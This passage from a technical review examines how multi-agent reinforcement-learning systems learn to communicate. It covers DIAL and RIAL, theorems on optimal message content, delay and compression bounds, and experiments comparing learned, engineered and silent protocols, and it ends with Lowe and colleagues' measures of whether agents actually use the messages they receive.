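which means $\varepsilon>0.2$. Until the lookout warns in more than 70% of blocked cases and fewer than 30% of clear ones, the car does best to ignore it, and the lookout gains nothing by becoming more accurate. Many training methods also pay a bonus for random behaviour, to encourage exploration, and that pushes the lookout back towards $\varepsilon=0$.

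Eccles and colleagues respond by paying each agent for its own half of communication. The sender earns a bonus for positive signalling, which means that its messages depend on what it has observed. The bonus builds on the mutual information between the message $m$ and the sender's history $x$,

$$I(m;x)=H(m)-H(m\mid x),$$

where the entropy $H$ measures unpredictability. This is high when the sender uses all its symbols overall but a predictable one in each situation. The receiver earns a bonus for positive listening, which means that its action probabilities change when the software blanks out the messages. Neither bonus favours useful messages, and most ways of reacting to a message actually harm the task. The bonuses only get the channel into use, so that the ordinary reward has something to improve.

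### A game in which the sender's signal is zero

Foerster and colleagues use a very small game to show why RIAL can stall where DIAL learns. Agent 1 sees a random bit $s_1$ and sends one bit $m$. Agent 2 sees its own random bit $s_2$ and the message, then chooses an action $a$, which is 0 or 1 here. The team's reward is

$$r=(-1)^{s_1+s_2+a},$$

which is $+1$ if the sum is even and $-1$ if it is odd. If agent 2 knew $s_1$, it could make the sum even every time, so a perfect protocol simply sends $s_1$.

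Before a protocol exists, agent 2 acts at random, and the reward is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often whatever agent 1 sends. The correct value estimate for every message is therefore 0, and the expected error from which a RIAL sender learns is

$$\mathbb E[\Delta Q(s_1,m)] = Q(s_1,m)-\mathbb E[r]=0-0=0.$$

Single episodes still produce errors, but these cancel on average. If agent 2 instead followed a fixed rule that ignored the message, the expected reward for a given $s_1$ might differ from zero, but it would be the same for both messages, so the sender would still have no reason to prefer one.

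In DIAL, the sender's average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb E\left[\big(Q(s_2,m,a)-r\big)\,\frac{\partial Q(s_2,m,a)}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

The middle factor is the slope of the receiver's estimate, which is how much the estimate changes when the message changes. An untrained network has a different slope for each combination of $s_2$ and $a$ because its starting parameters are random. The table shows an example with invented slopes and all estimates $Q$ starting at 0.

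| $s_2$ | $a$ | Slope | Reward if $s_1=0$ | $(Q-r)\times$ slope if $s_1=0$ | $(Q-r)\times$ slope if $s_1=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | +1 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | −1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | +1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Average | | | 0 | −0.15 | +0.15 |

The products don't cancel, even though the rewards do. Training moves the message in the opposite direction to the product, so the sender learns to output a larger number when $s_1=0$ and a smaller one when $s_1=1$. Once the messages differ, the receiver can start learning to tell the two cases apart. DIAL's products would also cancel if all four slopes were equal, but random starting parameters make that very unlikely.

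Foerster and colleagues also tried a richer game with the same structure. Two agents each see a red or green digit and may send one bit about it. Reporting whether the digit is odd or even earns twice the reward of reporting its colour. DIAL did far better than RIAL, whose agents fluctuated around poor solutions.

### How hard the search is in general

Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can remove the difficulty for every task. Finding the best joint strategy is NEXP-hard for a team that cannot communicate and still PSPACE-hard if the agents share everything they know, so nobody expects a practical algorithm to solve all large instances in either case.

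Liu and colleagues then look for conditions that make the problem easier. One is that each agent already knows whatever was known to the agents that influence it, which they call a quasi-classical information structure. Another is that agents decide what to share using only information that everyone has. Under these and some technical conditions, including sufficiently informative observations, they obtain algorithms with guarantees for several classes of problem. The algorithms run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

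The condition on sharing is severe. A car could transmit its camera view at every third step, but it could not decide to transmit because it had just seen a truck. The condition therefore rules out the kind of gate that IC3Net learns. Liu and colleagues show that without it, the problem is NP-hard again.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler case, in which an informed agent and an assistant play the same short game many times. In each round the informed agent sees the state and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both get the same reward. The paper gives efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes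 of problem are the same, which most researchers believe they are not. The 63% guarantee is for the worst game, and a team may do much better in an ordinary one.

The analysis separates the computational problem of finding a good pair of policies among exponentially many from the coordination problem of getting two separate learners to arrive at that pair. To solve the coordination problem, the informed agent plans both halves of the protocol and rarely changes its plan, while the assistant adapts quickly to the current code. In most deep-learning systems, both sides keep changing at once. The result suggests that making the sender's policy change more slowly might help, although the proof does not cover neural networks.

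### What the best message contains

Chauhan and Bera ask what an optimal protocol looks like when one agent may send only $R$ bits per decision, leaving aside how agents learn. Their three theorems draw on a common list of assumptions. States, actions, observations and messages are finite in number, and rewards are bounded. The agents know the protocol, the environment and its starting probabilities, and they can share random numbers. The channel has no memory and delivers each message within the same step.

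The theorem on content concerns the receiver's advantage, which is how much better one action is than the receiver's usual behaviour in the same situation. Let $H$ be the sender's history, $M$ its message and $U$ the shared random numbers. Let $\Psi$ be a summary of $H$ that keeps only what it implies about the receiver's own information and about the value of each possible response. In an optimal protocol, at every step where the bit limit actually costs something,

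$$I(H;M\mid\Psi,U)=0.$$

Anyone who knows $\Psi$ and $U$ therefore learns nothing more about the sender's history from the message. Chauhan and Bera prove this by contradiction. If an optimal message did reveal something more, the sender could replace it with a random message drawn using $\Psi$ alone. The receiver would do equally well, and the message would use less of the channel's capacity, so the original protocol could not have been optimal.

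Suppose a warehouse has 16 bays, four along each of four aisles. A ceiling camera sees which bay holds a parcel, and a robot must choose an aisle. Once in the right aisle, the robot can find the parcel by itself. If all 16 bays are equally likely, naming the bay takes 4 bits, but naming the aisle takes only 2 and tells the robot all it needs to know.

Suppose the camera can send only 2 bits and uses them to report how far down its aisle the parcel is. This message also narrows 16 bays to four, so it is as informative about what the camera sees as a message giving the aisle. But the robot has to guess the aisle and is right only a quarter of the time, whereas it would always be right if it knew the aisle. A training goal that rewards accurate description, such as Yoshida and Taniguchi's, scores both codes equally.

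Chauhan and Bera calculated the loss exactly for one small family of problems. The code that best reconstructed the state lost 47% of the value that communication could add, and it needed roughly twice as many bits to make up the loss. The percentage depends on the family of problems chosen, and the theorem establishes only the direction of the effect.

This kind of efficiency makes the system harder to monitor. Aisle numbers are enough to run the robot, but someone reading a log of them could not tell that the camera had misread the bay within the right aisle.

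### What compression costs over a long task

A short message may leave the receiver's beliefs slightly wrong, and the error can carry over into later steps. Let $e_t$ be the average gap between the belief that all the available information would support and the belief that the messages allow. If compression adds at most $\varepsilon$ of new error per step, then

$$e_t\le\rho\,e_{t-1}+\varepsilon,\qquad \rho=\sup_a\,(1-\mathfrak d(T_a))(2-\mathfrak d(Z_a)).$$

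Here $\mathfrak d(T_a)$ and $\mathfrak d(Z_a)$ are numbers between 0 and 1. Under action $a$, $\mathfrak d(T_a)$ is high when different states lead to similar next states, and $\mathfrak d(Z_a)$ is high when they lead to similar observations. Filter stability means $\rho<1$. Old errors then fade, and $e_t$ never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$.

As a simplified example, suppose a team loses reward at each step equal to its current error, with $\varepsilon=0.001$. If $\rho=0.5$, it loses at most 0.2 over 100 steps and 0.4 over 200. If errors never fade, it can lose about 5 over 100 steps and 20 over 200. This matches Chauhan and Bera's theorem, in which the loss grows in proportion to the horizon under filter stability and to the square of the horizon in the worst case.

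For tasks in which later rewards count in full, the proof adds that loss grows in proportion to the horizon only if the reward lost to a single wrong decision is limited, however much of the task remains. Dropping a part can meet this condition if the robot can pick it up again. A crash that ends production for the day does not, because the earlier it happens, the more reward is lost.

Exact calculations on small problems show the same pattern. In one family of problems, a failure repairs itself with a fixed probability at each step. When that probability was 90%, losses grew almost in proportion to the horizon, with an exponent of 1.08. The exponent was 1.73 at 5% and 2.01 with no repair. High $\rho$ does not always lead to the worst case, though, since losses in a tracking task stayed close to proportional to the horizon even when $\rho$ was well above 1.

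### When optimal protocols differ only in their labels

The task with four sectors and four symbols has 24 equally good codes. Even a game with two states and two signals has two, as *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes. If optimal protocols always differed only in their labels, a translation table would let agents from different teams understand each other.

Chauhan and Bera prove that they do under four further conditions:

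- The task has a finite horizon, and every agent receives each message without noise.
- The channel is too narrow to avoid all loss.
- The tasks are varied enough that merging any two meanings in the best protocol would cost reward.
- No two different ways of grouping situations into messages earn exactly the same reward.

Every optimal protocol then groups situations the same way, but the labels can still depend on what both agents know. For example, symbol 1 might mean "left" on odd steps and "right" on even ones, so the translator may need a separate table for each context.

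The condition about ties is essential. A sender with three symbols for four situations must give two situations the same symbol. If two different pairs tie for the least harmful to merge, separate teams can settle on codes that no relabelling turns into each other. Chauhan and Bera listed every optimal protocol for one small problem and grouped those that relabelling turns into each other. They found one group with two symbols, two groups with three, and one with four. Ties occur in symmetric problems, such as a junction with four identical approaches. In Chauhan and Bera's experiments with trained agents, relabelling recovered little of the lost understanding, though the tasks were a poor test of the theorem.

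### What a late message costs

Messages in real systems often arrive after the step in which the sender produced them. In *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) define communication gain as the difference in expected future reward between using a late message and having none. Delay cost reflects how differently the receiver would act with up-to-date information. A three-step-old report of an approaching truck may be better than no report, even though the truck has since turned off the road.

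Gao and colleagues measure the change in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\Delta_t$, which is zero when the up-to-date and late messages lead to the same action probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. Their theorem assumes that rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, that the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, and that each agent picks its action separately. The two policies it compares are identical except for the version of the message that one agent acts on. The return lost through delay is then at most

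$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\sqrt{\tfrac12\Delta_t}\right].$$

With $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a constant divergence of 0.02, the square-root term is 0.1. The discounted sum is $0.1\times10=1$ and the factor in front is 20, so the bound is 20. But total return with these rewards always lies between −10 and 10, so no two policies can differ by more than 20 and the bound adds no information. A divergence of 0.02 is quite small, roughly the result of moving the probability of braking from 50% to 60%. To bring the bound down to 1, that shift would have to shrink to about half a percentage point.

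The bound is loose because the proof assumes that every shift in probability moves the agent from the best possible outcome to the worst. It gets looser as future rewards count for more. At $\gamma=0.99$, the same divergence gives a bound of 2,000, ten times the largest possible gap.

The theorem is more useful for design, because it singles out the steps where lateness changes what the receiver does. Gao and colleagues turn this into a score,

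$$\text{score}=\text{communication gain}-\lambda\times\text{delay cost},$$

and an agent requests a message only if it predicts a positive score. The weight $\lambda$ is needed because gain is in units of reward and divergence is not. There is something odd about subtracting the cost. The receiver cannot have the up-to-date message, so its real choice is between the late one and nothing, and the gain already compares those two. The cost term may still help in practice if the learned estimates of gain are unreliable. Gao and colleagues did get better results with a moderate $\lambda$ than with none.

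### Applying the theorems to trained networks

Chauhan and Bera's results on content and labels describe optimal protocols, which training is not guaranteed to reach, but they can still help diagnose failures. If an engineered sender succeeds with 2 bits and a learned sender fails with the same 2 bits, the problem must be the training rather than the width of the channel. A network that sends irrelevant details is consistent with the theorem on content, because either its protocol is not optimal or it has bits to spare.

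The delay bound holds for any network that meets its assumptions, however badly trained, so it could in principle form part of a safety argument. But someone would have to measure the divergence in a simulator that can supply the up-to-date message, and the result would be only as reliable as the simulator. At realistic values, the bound would probably still be too loose to rule anything out.

The assumptions also need checking for each system. The assumption of finitely many states and messages suits a grid world better than a CommNet car that sends 50 real numbers. Since $\rho$ is a property of the environment, nobody can read it off a trained network. Estimating it for a factory or a road would require a model of how every state leads to the next.

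Even a tight bound on lost return would not limit accidents, because under a reward like Traffic Junction's, shorter waits can offset extra collisions. A robustness certificate is instead a guarantee about what an agent will do when an attacker tampers with its messages. An engineer who wants to limit accidents would need a bound on the collisions themselves, and none of these theorems provides one.

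## Experiments comparing learned protocols with silence and with engineered ones

Two comparisons help to judge a learned protocol. Training the same agents without messages shows whether the task needs communication, and giving them an engineered protocol with the same number of bits shows how much they can achieve with that capacity. Few experiments include both comparisons. Chauhan and Bera's is the most careful of those that do, and it also penalizes communication at the same rate under both protocols.

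### Equal bit budgets

Chauhan and Bera built three simulated arenas. In each, one agent sees a hidden variable with four possible values, and its partner has to act on it. The arenas differ in how strongly physics links the two bodies:

- **Uncoupled.** The aerial observer and the ground vehicle never touch. The vehicle has four seconds to reach the goal and cannot detect it from more than 0.7 metres away.
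- **Partly coupled.** Two robot arms grip a bar and have three seconds to lift it and carry it to a target that only one of them sees. The software also hides the bar and the partner's hand from the other arm, which could otherwise follow the bar's movement.
- **Rigidly coupled.** Two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles, and only one of them sees where it has to go.

The engineered sender names the correct value with one of four symbols. The learned sender has a trained codebook of four entries, so both use 2 bits per decision. In both cases the receiver learns by trial and error how to respond, so people designed only the sender's half of the engineered protocol. In an extra condition, the oracle, the message has no bit limit. Each condition had 25 training runs with different random seeds, each lasting 15 million steps. The table shows mean success rates.

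| Arena | Silence | Learned | Engineered | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Partly coupled | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Rigidly coupled | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The humanoids needed no messages because each could feel the other's direction through the handles. In the uncoupled arena, both protocols worked almost perfectly. The silent vehicle scored zero there, but that comparison exaggerates the benefit of messages because the vehicle had learned to stand still, whereas a script that guesses a sector and drives there succeeds in 24% of episodes.

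The protocols differ only in the partly coupled arena. The learned sender's success rate is 0.068 higher than silence's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.40). The engineered sender's is 0.374 higher than the learned one's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.50. The runs form two clusters, one of mostly successful teams and one of mostly unsuccessful ones, so a mean describes few of them well. Chauhan and Bera therefore also report the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. It is 1.000 for the engineered sender, 0.482 for the learned one and 0.368 for silence.

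Chauhan and Bera tested whether the codebook was just a poor way to learn by giving other methods the same 2 bits. RIAL, whose sender learns from reward alone, scored 0.691, which was clearly better than silence but 0.245 below the engineered sender. A modified version of DIAL's discretise/regularise unit scored 0.486, no better than silence. Adding a central critic to the codebook method did not help either (0.531, in 11 runs). RIAL's lead is surprising because DIAL learned faster in Foerster and colleagues' original experiments.

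### Why the gap points to discovery

The engineered sender succeeds with the same four symbols, so bandwidth cannot explain the gap. That leaves three explanations. The learned sender might be unable to express a useful code, might learn one and then lose it, or might never learn one.

To separate these explanations, Chauhan and Bera took the trained networks from an engineered run and continued training with a learned sender and a fresh codebook. The receiver already responded to a four-symbol code, so the sender only had to learn which symbol produced which response. Mean success rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Of the 25 runs, 16 improved, 7 stayed level and 2 got worse. The engineered sender still scored 0.079 higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The restarted teams could evidently express a working code and keep it, so the obstacle was discovering one, as the joint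 exploration problem would suggest.

The jump from 0.562 to 0.857 overstates the effect of having a competent listener, because the restarted teams also inherited trained arm movements and a trained critic, and had twice as much training in total. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge this and base their conclusion on ruling out other explanations. But some silent teams did well in this arena, so teams with better-trained arms might succeed more often without using messages. Restarting a silent team from the same networks would have tested that. Discovery is still the most likely explanation, because assigning four symbols to four values that the sender can see is trivial for a neural network.

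The evidence that physical coupling determines the value of messages is weaker, because a vehicle, a pair of arms and a pair of humanoids differ in much more than coupling. Chauhan and Bera could have isolated its effect by letting the second arm see the bar again, but they did not test this. They also tried only one family of learning algorithms and one length of training. Longer training might matter, since one channel in their experiments looked like a failure at 0.38 and later reached 0.98.

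### A comparison of 24 bits with one

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, found an even larger gap, but their two protocols used messages of very different sizes. Two agents on a grid must stand on two different goals within 200 steps, and each sees only what is within two cells. In the learned protocol, an agent sends 1 bit per step. In the engineered one, it predicts its next three steps with a learned world model and compresses this plan into eight symbols from an alphabet of eight, or 24 bits. The engineered protocol succeeded in 99.9% of episodes on a 10×10 grid and 96.5% on a 15×15 grid, compared with 30.8% and 12.2% for the learned one. Silent agents never succeeded on either grid.

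The difference in bits alone could account for the result. The engineered messages also have no fixed meaning. The designers decided that a message should summarise a plan, and training determined how. So the experiment compares two learned protocols, one of which has a wider channel and a helpful structure.

Another test supports the view that discovery is the main problem. Hill and colleagues widened the learned channel, expecting better results, but only a single symbol with two or three possible values got above 1% success. A larger alphabet gives the sender more to try, while the reward stays just as rare. The learned protocol would probably have done worse with 24 bits and no other change.

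The silent agents' 0% score is an unfair baseline and does not show that the task requires communication, because training failed to find a strategy that works without messages. On the smaller grid, each agent could walk a loop through all 100 cells in 100 steps, stopping at the first free goal. With a fixed rule for who gives way when they arrive together, both would succeed.

### A study in which the learned protocol won

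In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, Zhang (2026) reports the opposite result. Two agents start in fixed corners of a 5×5 grid and must stand on a treasure at the same time. Over the last 100 of 500 training episodes, averaged across ten runs, teams with a learned protocol needed 28.7 steps and teams with an engineered one needed 43.2. Both protocols used four symbols. Zhang takes the difference as evidence against the philosophical view that thinking requires a language-like medium, reasoning that a human-designed code forces the agents to translate.

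Both protocols had 2 bits, as in Chauhan and Bera's experiment, so the difference in tasks can explain why the results conflict, but bit budgets cannot. Each of Zhang's agents sees the treasure and its own position, so without any message it could walk straight to the treasure, in at most eight moves from any corner, and wait there. The agents moved at random 10% of the time, which would slow them a little, but not to 28.7 steps. So the study compares two teams that had not yet learned an easy task.

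The engineered symbol was also of little use, because it gave the sender's rough direction from the treasure, which the partner did not need to know to reach the treasure. In Chauhan and Bera's arenas, the engineered symbol gives the receiver exactly the fact it lacks.

| | Chauhan and Bera, partly coupled | Hill and colleagues, 10×10 grid | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the receiver cannot see | The target, the bar and its partner's hand | Anything more than two cells away | Its partner |
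| Bits per message, engineered and learned | 2 and 2 | 24 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Training runs | 25 | Not stated | 10 |
| Silence | 0.494 | 0% | Not tested |
| Engineered | 0.936 | 99.9% | 43.2 steps |
| Learned | 0.562 | 30.8% | 28.7 steps |

Zhang's experiment had no silent team, so it can't show whether the learned messages helped or the engineered ones hurt performance. The learned condition also had an extra trainable network for producing messages. Finally, Zhang trained separate teams for the two protocols, although the "attenuation" in the title is supposed to appear when agents have to give up their own code for a human one.

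Some of the paper's numbers are also wrong. It reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the learned code, but four symbols can carry at most 2 bits. Its conclusion reports "50.5% fewer steps" for the learned protocol, but 28.7 is about 34% fewer than 43.2. The paper's result should count for little against the matched-rate experiment.

### How much traffic a team can do without

Most bandwidth experiments compare learned protocols only with each other, and even that is difficult to do fairly. In *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026) point out that many systems use the same vector to choose an action and to send as the message. Shortening the message then also leaves the agent less room to process its own observations, so a drop in performance may not be caused by the receivers getting less information. Their design, SLIM, gives messages a separate, smaller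 vector.

They also propose a common budget $\beta$ for comparing systems,

$$\sigma\times k\times d\le\beta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the share of the team that an agent sends to, $k$ the number of rounds per step and $d$ the count of numbers in a message. A CommNet car that broadcasts 50 numbers in two rounds uses 100. An agent that sends 16 numbers once to a quarter of its team uses 4. The measure counts numbers and ignores how many bits each one takes, so it cannot compare these systems with a 4-bit codebook.

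**Codebooks and gates.** Farooq and Iqbal combined an information bottleneck, a codebook and a gate, and tested the method on a simulated search-and-rescue task. Four agents look for three to five targets on a 20×20 grid, and each sees a 5×5 area. Over eight seeds, the method succeeded in 38.8% of episodes with 800 bits per episode. Agents that shared their complete observations succeeded in 35.2% with 2,800 bits, and silent agents in 13.8%. A fixed schedule with about the same traffic (850 bits) reached 26.5%, so learning when to send helped on this task. An engineer would probably have written a better rule than a fixed schedule, such as sending a message on sighting a target, but the experiment included no such rule and no messages with engineered meanings.

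Agents with complete observations have at least as much information as agents with 4-bit codes, so their lower score must come from training, if it is lower at all. When Farooq and Iqbal enlarged the full-communication network to match the size of their own, it reached 36.1%, compared with 38.8% for their method. The p-value for that difference is 0.048, above the 0.01 threshold they set for their tests. A safer reading is that their method matched full communication with much less traffic.

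The size of the saving is unclear. Farooq and Iqbal report 71%, but they probably undercounted the bits needed for full communication, in which case the true saving is larger. Their method sends about 200 four-bit messages per episode. If the full-communication agents sent at least as many messages, their total of 2,800 bits would leave at most 14 bits for each view of 25 cells, which is less than one bit per cell. A stricter gate cut traffic further, to 450 bits, but success fell to 32.1%, and at 200 bits only 18.9% of episodes succeeded.

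Chauhan and Bera's own version of this method scored 0.930 at 2 bits in the uncoupled arena, a little below the plain codebook's 0.983.

**Variable precision.** Kapoor and colleagues report that learning how precisely to send each number reduced the bits sent by one to five orders of magnitude in Traffic Junction, predator-and-prey and simulated football, usually without lowering success. They ran five seeds per condition, and the confidence intervals are wide in the hardest tasks. The baseline is easy to beat because the original systems send every number at 32 bits.

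In their small test with six goals, a standard variable-length code based on how often each goal occurs would use 1 bit for the most common goal and 5 bits for each of the two rarest. It would average 1.84 bits, against 4.75 for the learned code. So a learned protocol can be far more compact than a vector of 32-bit numbers and still use more than twice as many bits as an engineered code.

**Lossy compression.** Pina and colleagues compressed MARC's messages with the discrete cosine transform, which is also used to compress images and audio. The transform rewrites a message of ten numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The sender transmits only some of the wave strengths, and the receiver uses them to rebuild an approximate message. Performance fell as compression increased, but the agents could still learn their tasks. In one StarCraft battle of two units against 64, a team with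 compressed messages did far better than the same kind of team without messages.

The results appear only as learning curves, so exact losses are hard to determine. The degree of compression is also unclear. According to the text, 40% compression leaves six of the ten numbers, but the captions describe messages compressed to 40% of their original size, which would leave four.

The agents also trained with the compression in place. Gradients can pass through the transform and its inverse, which are fixed calculations, so the networks can learn to put the important information in the part of the message that survives. The experiment shows that a team can learn to manage with shorter messages, but not what happens when a channel suddenly narrows after training.

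### Removing messages after training

MUTE, the system that Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, propose, starts with unlimited communication. Agents train for 2 million steps with every message getting through. For another 500,000 steps, a separate network learns to estimate what each message is worth,

$$\Delta Q_i = Q_{tot}(\text{actions with message } i)-Q_{tot}(\text{actions without it}),$$

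where $Q_{tot}$ is the team's estimated future reward. During the last 1.5 million steps, training shrinks the messages with low estimated value towards zero. An anchoring penalty keeps each agent's action values close to what they were before.

Zuo and colleagues tested MUTE, which builds on the full-communication system MASIA, on ten tasks with five seeds each. In Hallway, four agents in corridors of different lengths must all reach the end at the same step, and each sees only its own position. MUTE won every time with about 3% of the original traffic. In a Traffic Junction variant where cars cannot see each other, it succeeded in 84% of episodes with 2% of the traffic. In one StarCraft task, it still needed 23% of the traffic and won 81% of the time. In a battle with randomised units, MUTE won 55% of the time with 3% of the traffic, while MASIA won 49%.

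Two control experiments support the design. Without the anchoring penalty, the win rate in one battle fell from about 95% to below 30%. Removing messages at random reduced the win rate in another battle to about 50%, while MUTE kept it at about 80% with the same amount of traffic. So the value estimates identify messages that matter more than others.

Starting with a wide channel works for MUTE but failed for Hill and colleagues, perhaps because the senders learn differently. Hill's agents had to find useful symbols by trial and reward, so every extra symbol made the search longer. MUTE's messages are continuous vectors, and gradients from the receivers can improve all their components at once. If this explanation is right, a wide channel can make useful messages easier to find when gradients pass through it, and designers can narrow it later.

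Zuo and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much return MUTE can lose. The bound is the sum of the value thresholds for the removed messages, the estimation errors and a term for interactions between messages, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, it allows a loss of 5 when MUTE removes five messages per step worth up to 0.01 each, before counting any errors. The proof assumes the errors stay within known limits. A warning that matters once in 10,000 episodes has little effect on the estimator's average error, so MUTE might learn to drop it without any visible loss of return.

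### What a difference in reward can show

A large reduction in traffic means little if the task never needed messages. In Corridor, another of MUTE's StarCraft tasks, MUTE won 73% of battles with about 1% of the traffic, but silent agents trained for the same 4 million steps won 77%. Even Hallway has a silent solution, provided the agents can count steps and their moves are reliable. The longest corridor has ten cells, so an agent that starts $d$ cells from the end can wait $10-d$ steps and then walk, and every agent arrives at step 10. The silent teams in the experiment did not learn to do this, which again reflects their training.

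The apparent value of communication depends on how well the silent team has learned. In Zhao and colleagues' network-defence task, silent agents scored 1,436, which was 81% of the 1,763 scored by agents that observed everything. Three communication methods scored between 1,517 and 1,623. With a different learning algorithm, silent agents achieved a smaller share of the fully informed score, so communication had more room to improve scores in the same task.

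The number of training runs matters most when runs either succeed or fail outright. If two equally good methods each succeed in half of their runs, a comparison with five seeds each will show a difference of at least two successes, or 40 percentage points, about a third of the time by chance. With 25 seeds each, a gap of at least 40 points occurs less than 1% of the time. Chauhan and Bera estimated the benefit of restarting at 0.372 after 12 seeds, 0.272 after 16 and 0.295 after 25. Many of the bandwidth results rest on five to eight seeds, enough to detect large and consistent effects but not to rank methods a few points apart.

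Tuning can also decide a close comparison, and a small lead under one of the following three defensible approaches could disappear under another. Farooq and Iqbal tried 100 settings for every baseline, with five seeds each. Chauhan and Bera used the same networks and training procedure for all their methods, which makes the comparison even but may not suit every method equally well. Zuo and colleagues used the baselines' original code.

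A small simulator can show that a training method fails to find a protocol that exists, provided the experiment uses enough seeds, a fair silent baseline and equal bit budgets. Chauhan and Bera's experiment does this well. It cannot show that engineered protocols are better in general, because its designers knew that the receiver lacked one fact with four possible values. None of the three comparisons with engineered messages tests the case that favours learning, in which nobody knows beforehand what information a teammate will need.

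## Experiments that test whether messages are used and what they mean

An agent's messages can closely track its next action even though no other agent uses them. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found this in pairs of agents playing matrix games, where a table gives each agent's reward for every pair of actions. Each round used new random rewards, which both agents could see, and the agents' interests only partly overlapped. Before acting, each agent sent one symbol. After training, an agent's symbol helped to predict its own next action, but in most games its partner would have acted the same way whatever symbol it received.

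### Positive signalling and positive listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguish between positive signalling and positive listening, the two behaviours that Eccles and colleagues' bonuses reward. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if even one message it receives changes its behaviour. Almost any trained team meets both definitions at least weakly, so the strength of each behaviour is what matters.

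One measure of positive signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$SC=\sum_{a}\sum_{m}p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Here $p(a,m)$ is the share of games in which the agent sends $m$ and then takes $a$. The score is zero if the action is independent of the message. With two actions and natural logarithms, it cannot exceed 0.69. The table shows the scores for games with two, four and eight actions per agent.

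| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols delivered instead of the real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message outputs left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the second row, the software replaced every symbol with a random one before delivery, so the original symbols could not have helped anyone. Speaker consistency and reward hardly changed. In the smallest games, the reward was 1.42, compared with 1.43 in ordinary training.

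The network's design caused this effect. The action and message outputs shared the same layers, which had to sort situations by the action each one called for in order to choose good actions. Messages therefore varied with the action even when the message output's own parameters stayed random (third row). Most of the effect disappeared when actions and messages came from separate networks.

The partner also had little to gain from the messages. Lowe and colleagues trained extra networks to predict an agent's action, and these did about as well without the symbol as with it, because the payoff tables already contained most of the information they needed. A message would be more useful to a car that cannot see around a corner. So the experiment does not suggest that agents usually ignore each other, nor do Lowe and colleagues claim this. But many systems share layers between actions and messages,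 and any of them could produce the same false sign of communication.

### Changing a message and recording the response

To test whether an agent uses the messages it receives, researchers have to change a message and see whether the agent acts differently. Correlating one agent's messages with the other's actions over many games is not enough. Suppose an agent always announces its action truthfully, and its partner always gives the best reply. The payoffs vary between games, so the best reply to any given announcement is action 1 in half of the games and action 2 in the other half. Averaged over games, the announcements and replies look unrelated, although the partner relies on every announcement.

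Lowe and colleagues therefore propose a measure that works within each game, the causal influence of communication (CIC). Its one-step version works as follows:

1. Generate a new game and give each agent its observation.
2. Insert each possible message $m_j$ into the receiver's input in turn, leave everything else unchanged, and read off the receiver's action probabilities $p(a\mid m_j)$.
3. Multiply these by a weight $p(m_j)$ for each message to get $p(a,m_j)$, and add up over the messages to get $p(a)$.
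4. Calculate the mutual information between message and action for this game, with the same formula as before.
5. Repeat for many games and average the results.

Suppose car A brakes in half of all situations. It sends 1 whenever it is about to brake and 0 whenever it is about to drive on. Only two of the four combinations of message and action ever occur, each with probability 0.5. Using logarithms to base 2, which give the result in bits, speaker consistency is

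$$SC = 2\times 0.5\,\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.5\times0.5}=1\text{ bit},$$

the maximum for two actions. Car B brakes with probability 0.3 whichever message arrives. If both messages have weight 0.5, then $p(\text{brake},m)=0.15$ for each of them, which is exactly $p(\text{brake})\,p(m)=0.3\times0.5$. The logarithm of their ratio is zero, and the same holds for driving on, so CIC is zero. If B instead braked with probability 0.9 after a 1 and 0.1 after a 0, CIC would be 0.53 bits.

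This example weights the messages equally, but the printed algorithm weights each message $m_j$ by the probability that the sender would send it in that situation. If a well-trained sender always sends the same message in a given situation, that message has weight 1 and the others have weight 0, so the formula gives zero even when the receiver obeys every message. Using CIC to audit a finished protocol therefore requires weights other than these probabilities.

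The published scores also need a correction. Under the formula, an ignored message should score 0, but the paper gives the minimum as 1.386 for four possible symbols, 1.792 for six and 2.303 for ten. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, so the calculation probably included an extra constant. Subtracting it gives an average influence of 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000. In the smallest games, 89% of scores were within 2% of the minimum, and in the largest 99.9% were. The random-symbol experiment, which does not depend on the formula, also suggests that messages had little influence.

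Messages can have a high CIC without being useful. For example, a receiver that steered into a wall after every warning would score highly. The one-step version of CIC also misses delayed reactions. For longer tasks, Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages and tracking the other agents' behaviour for several steps.

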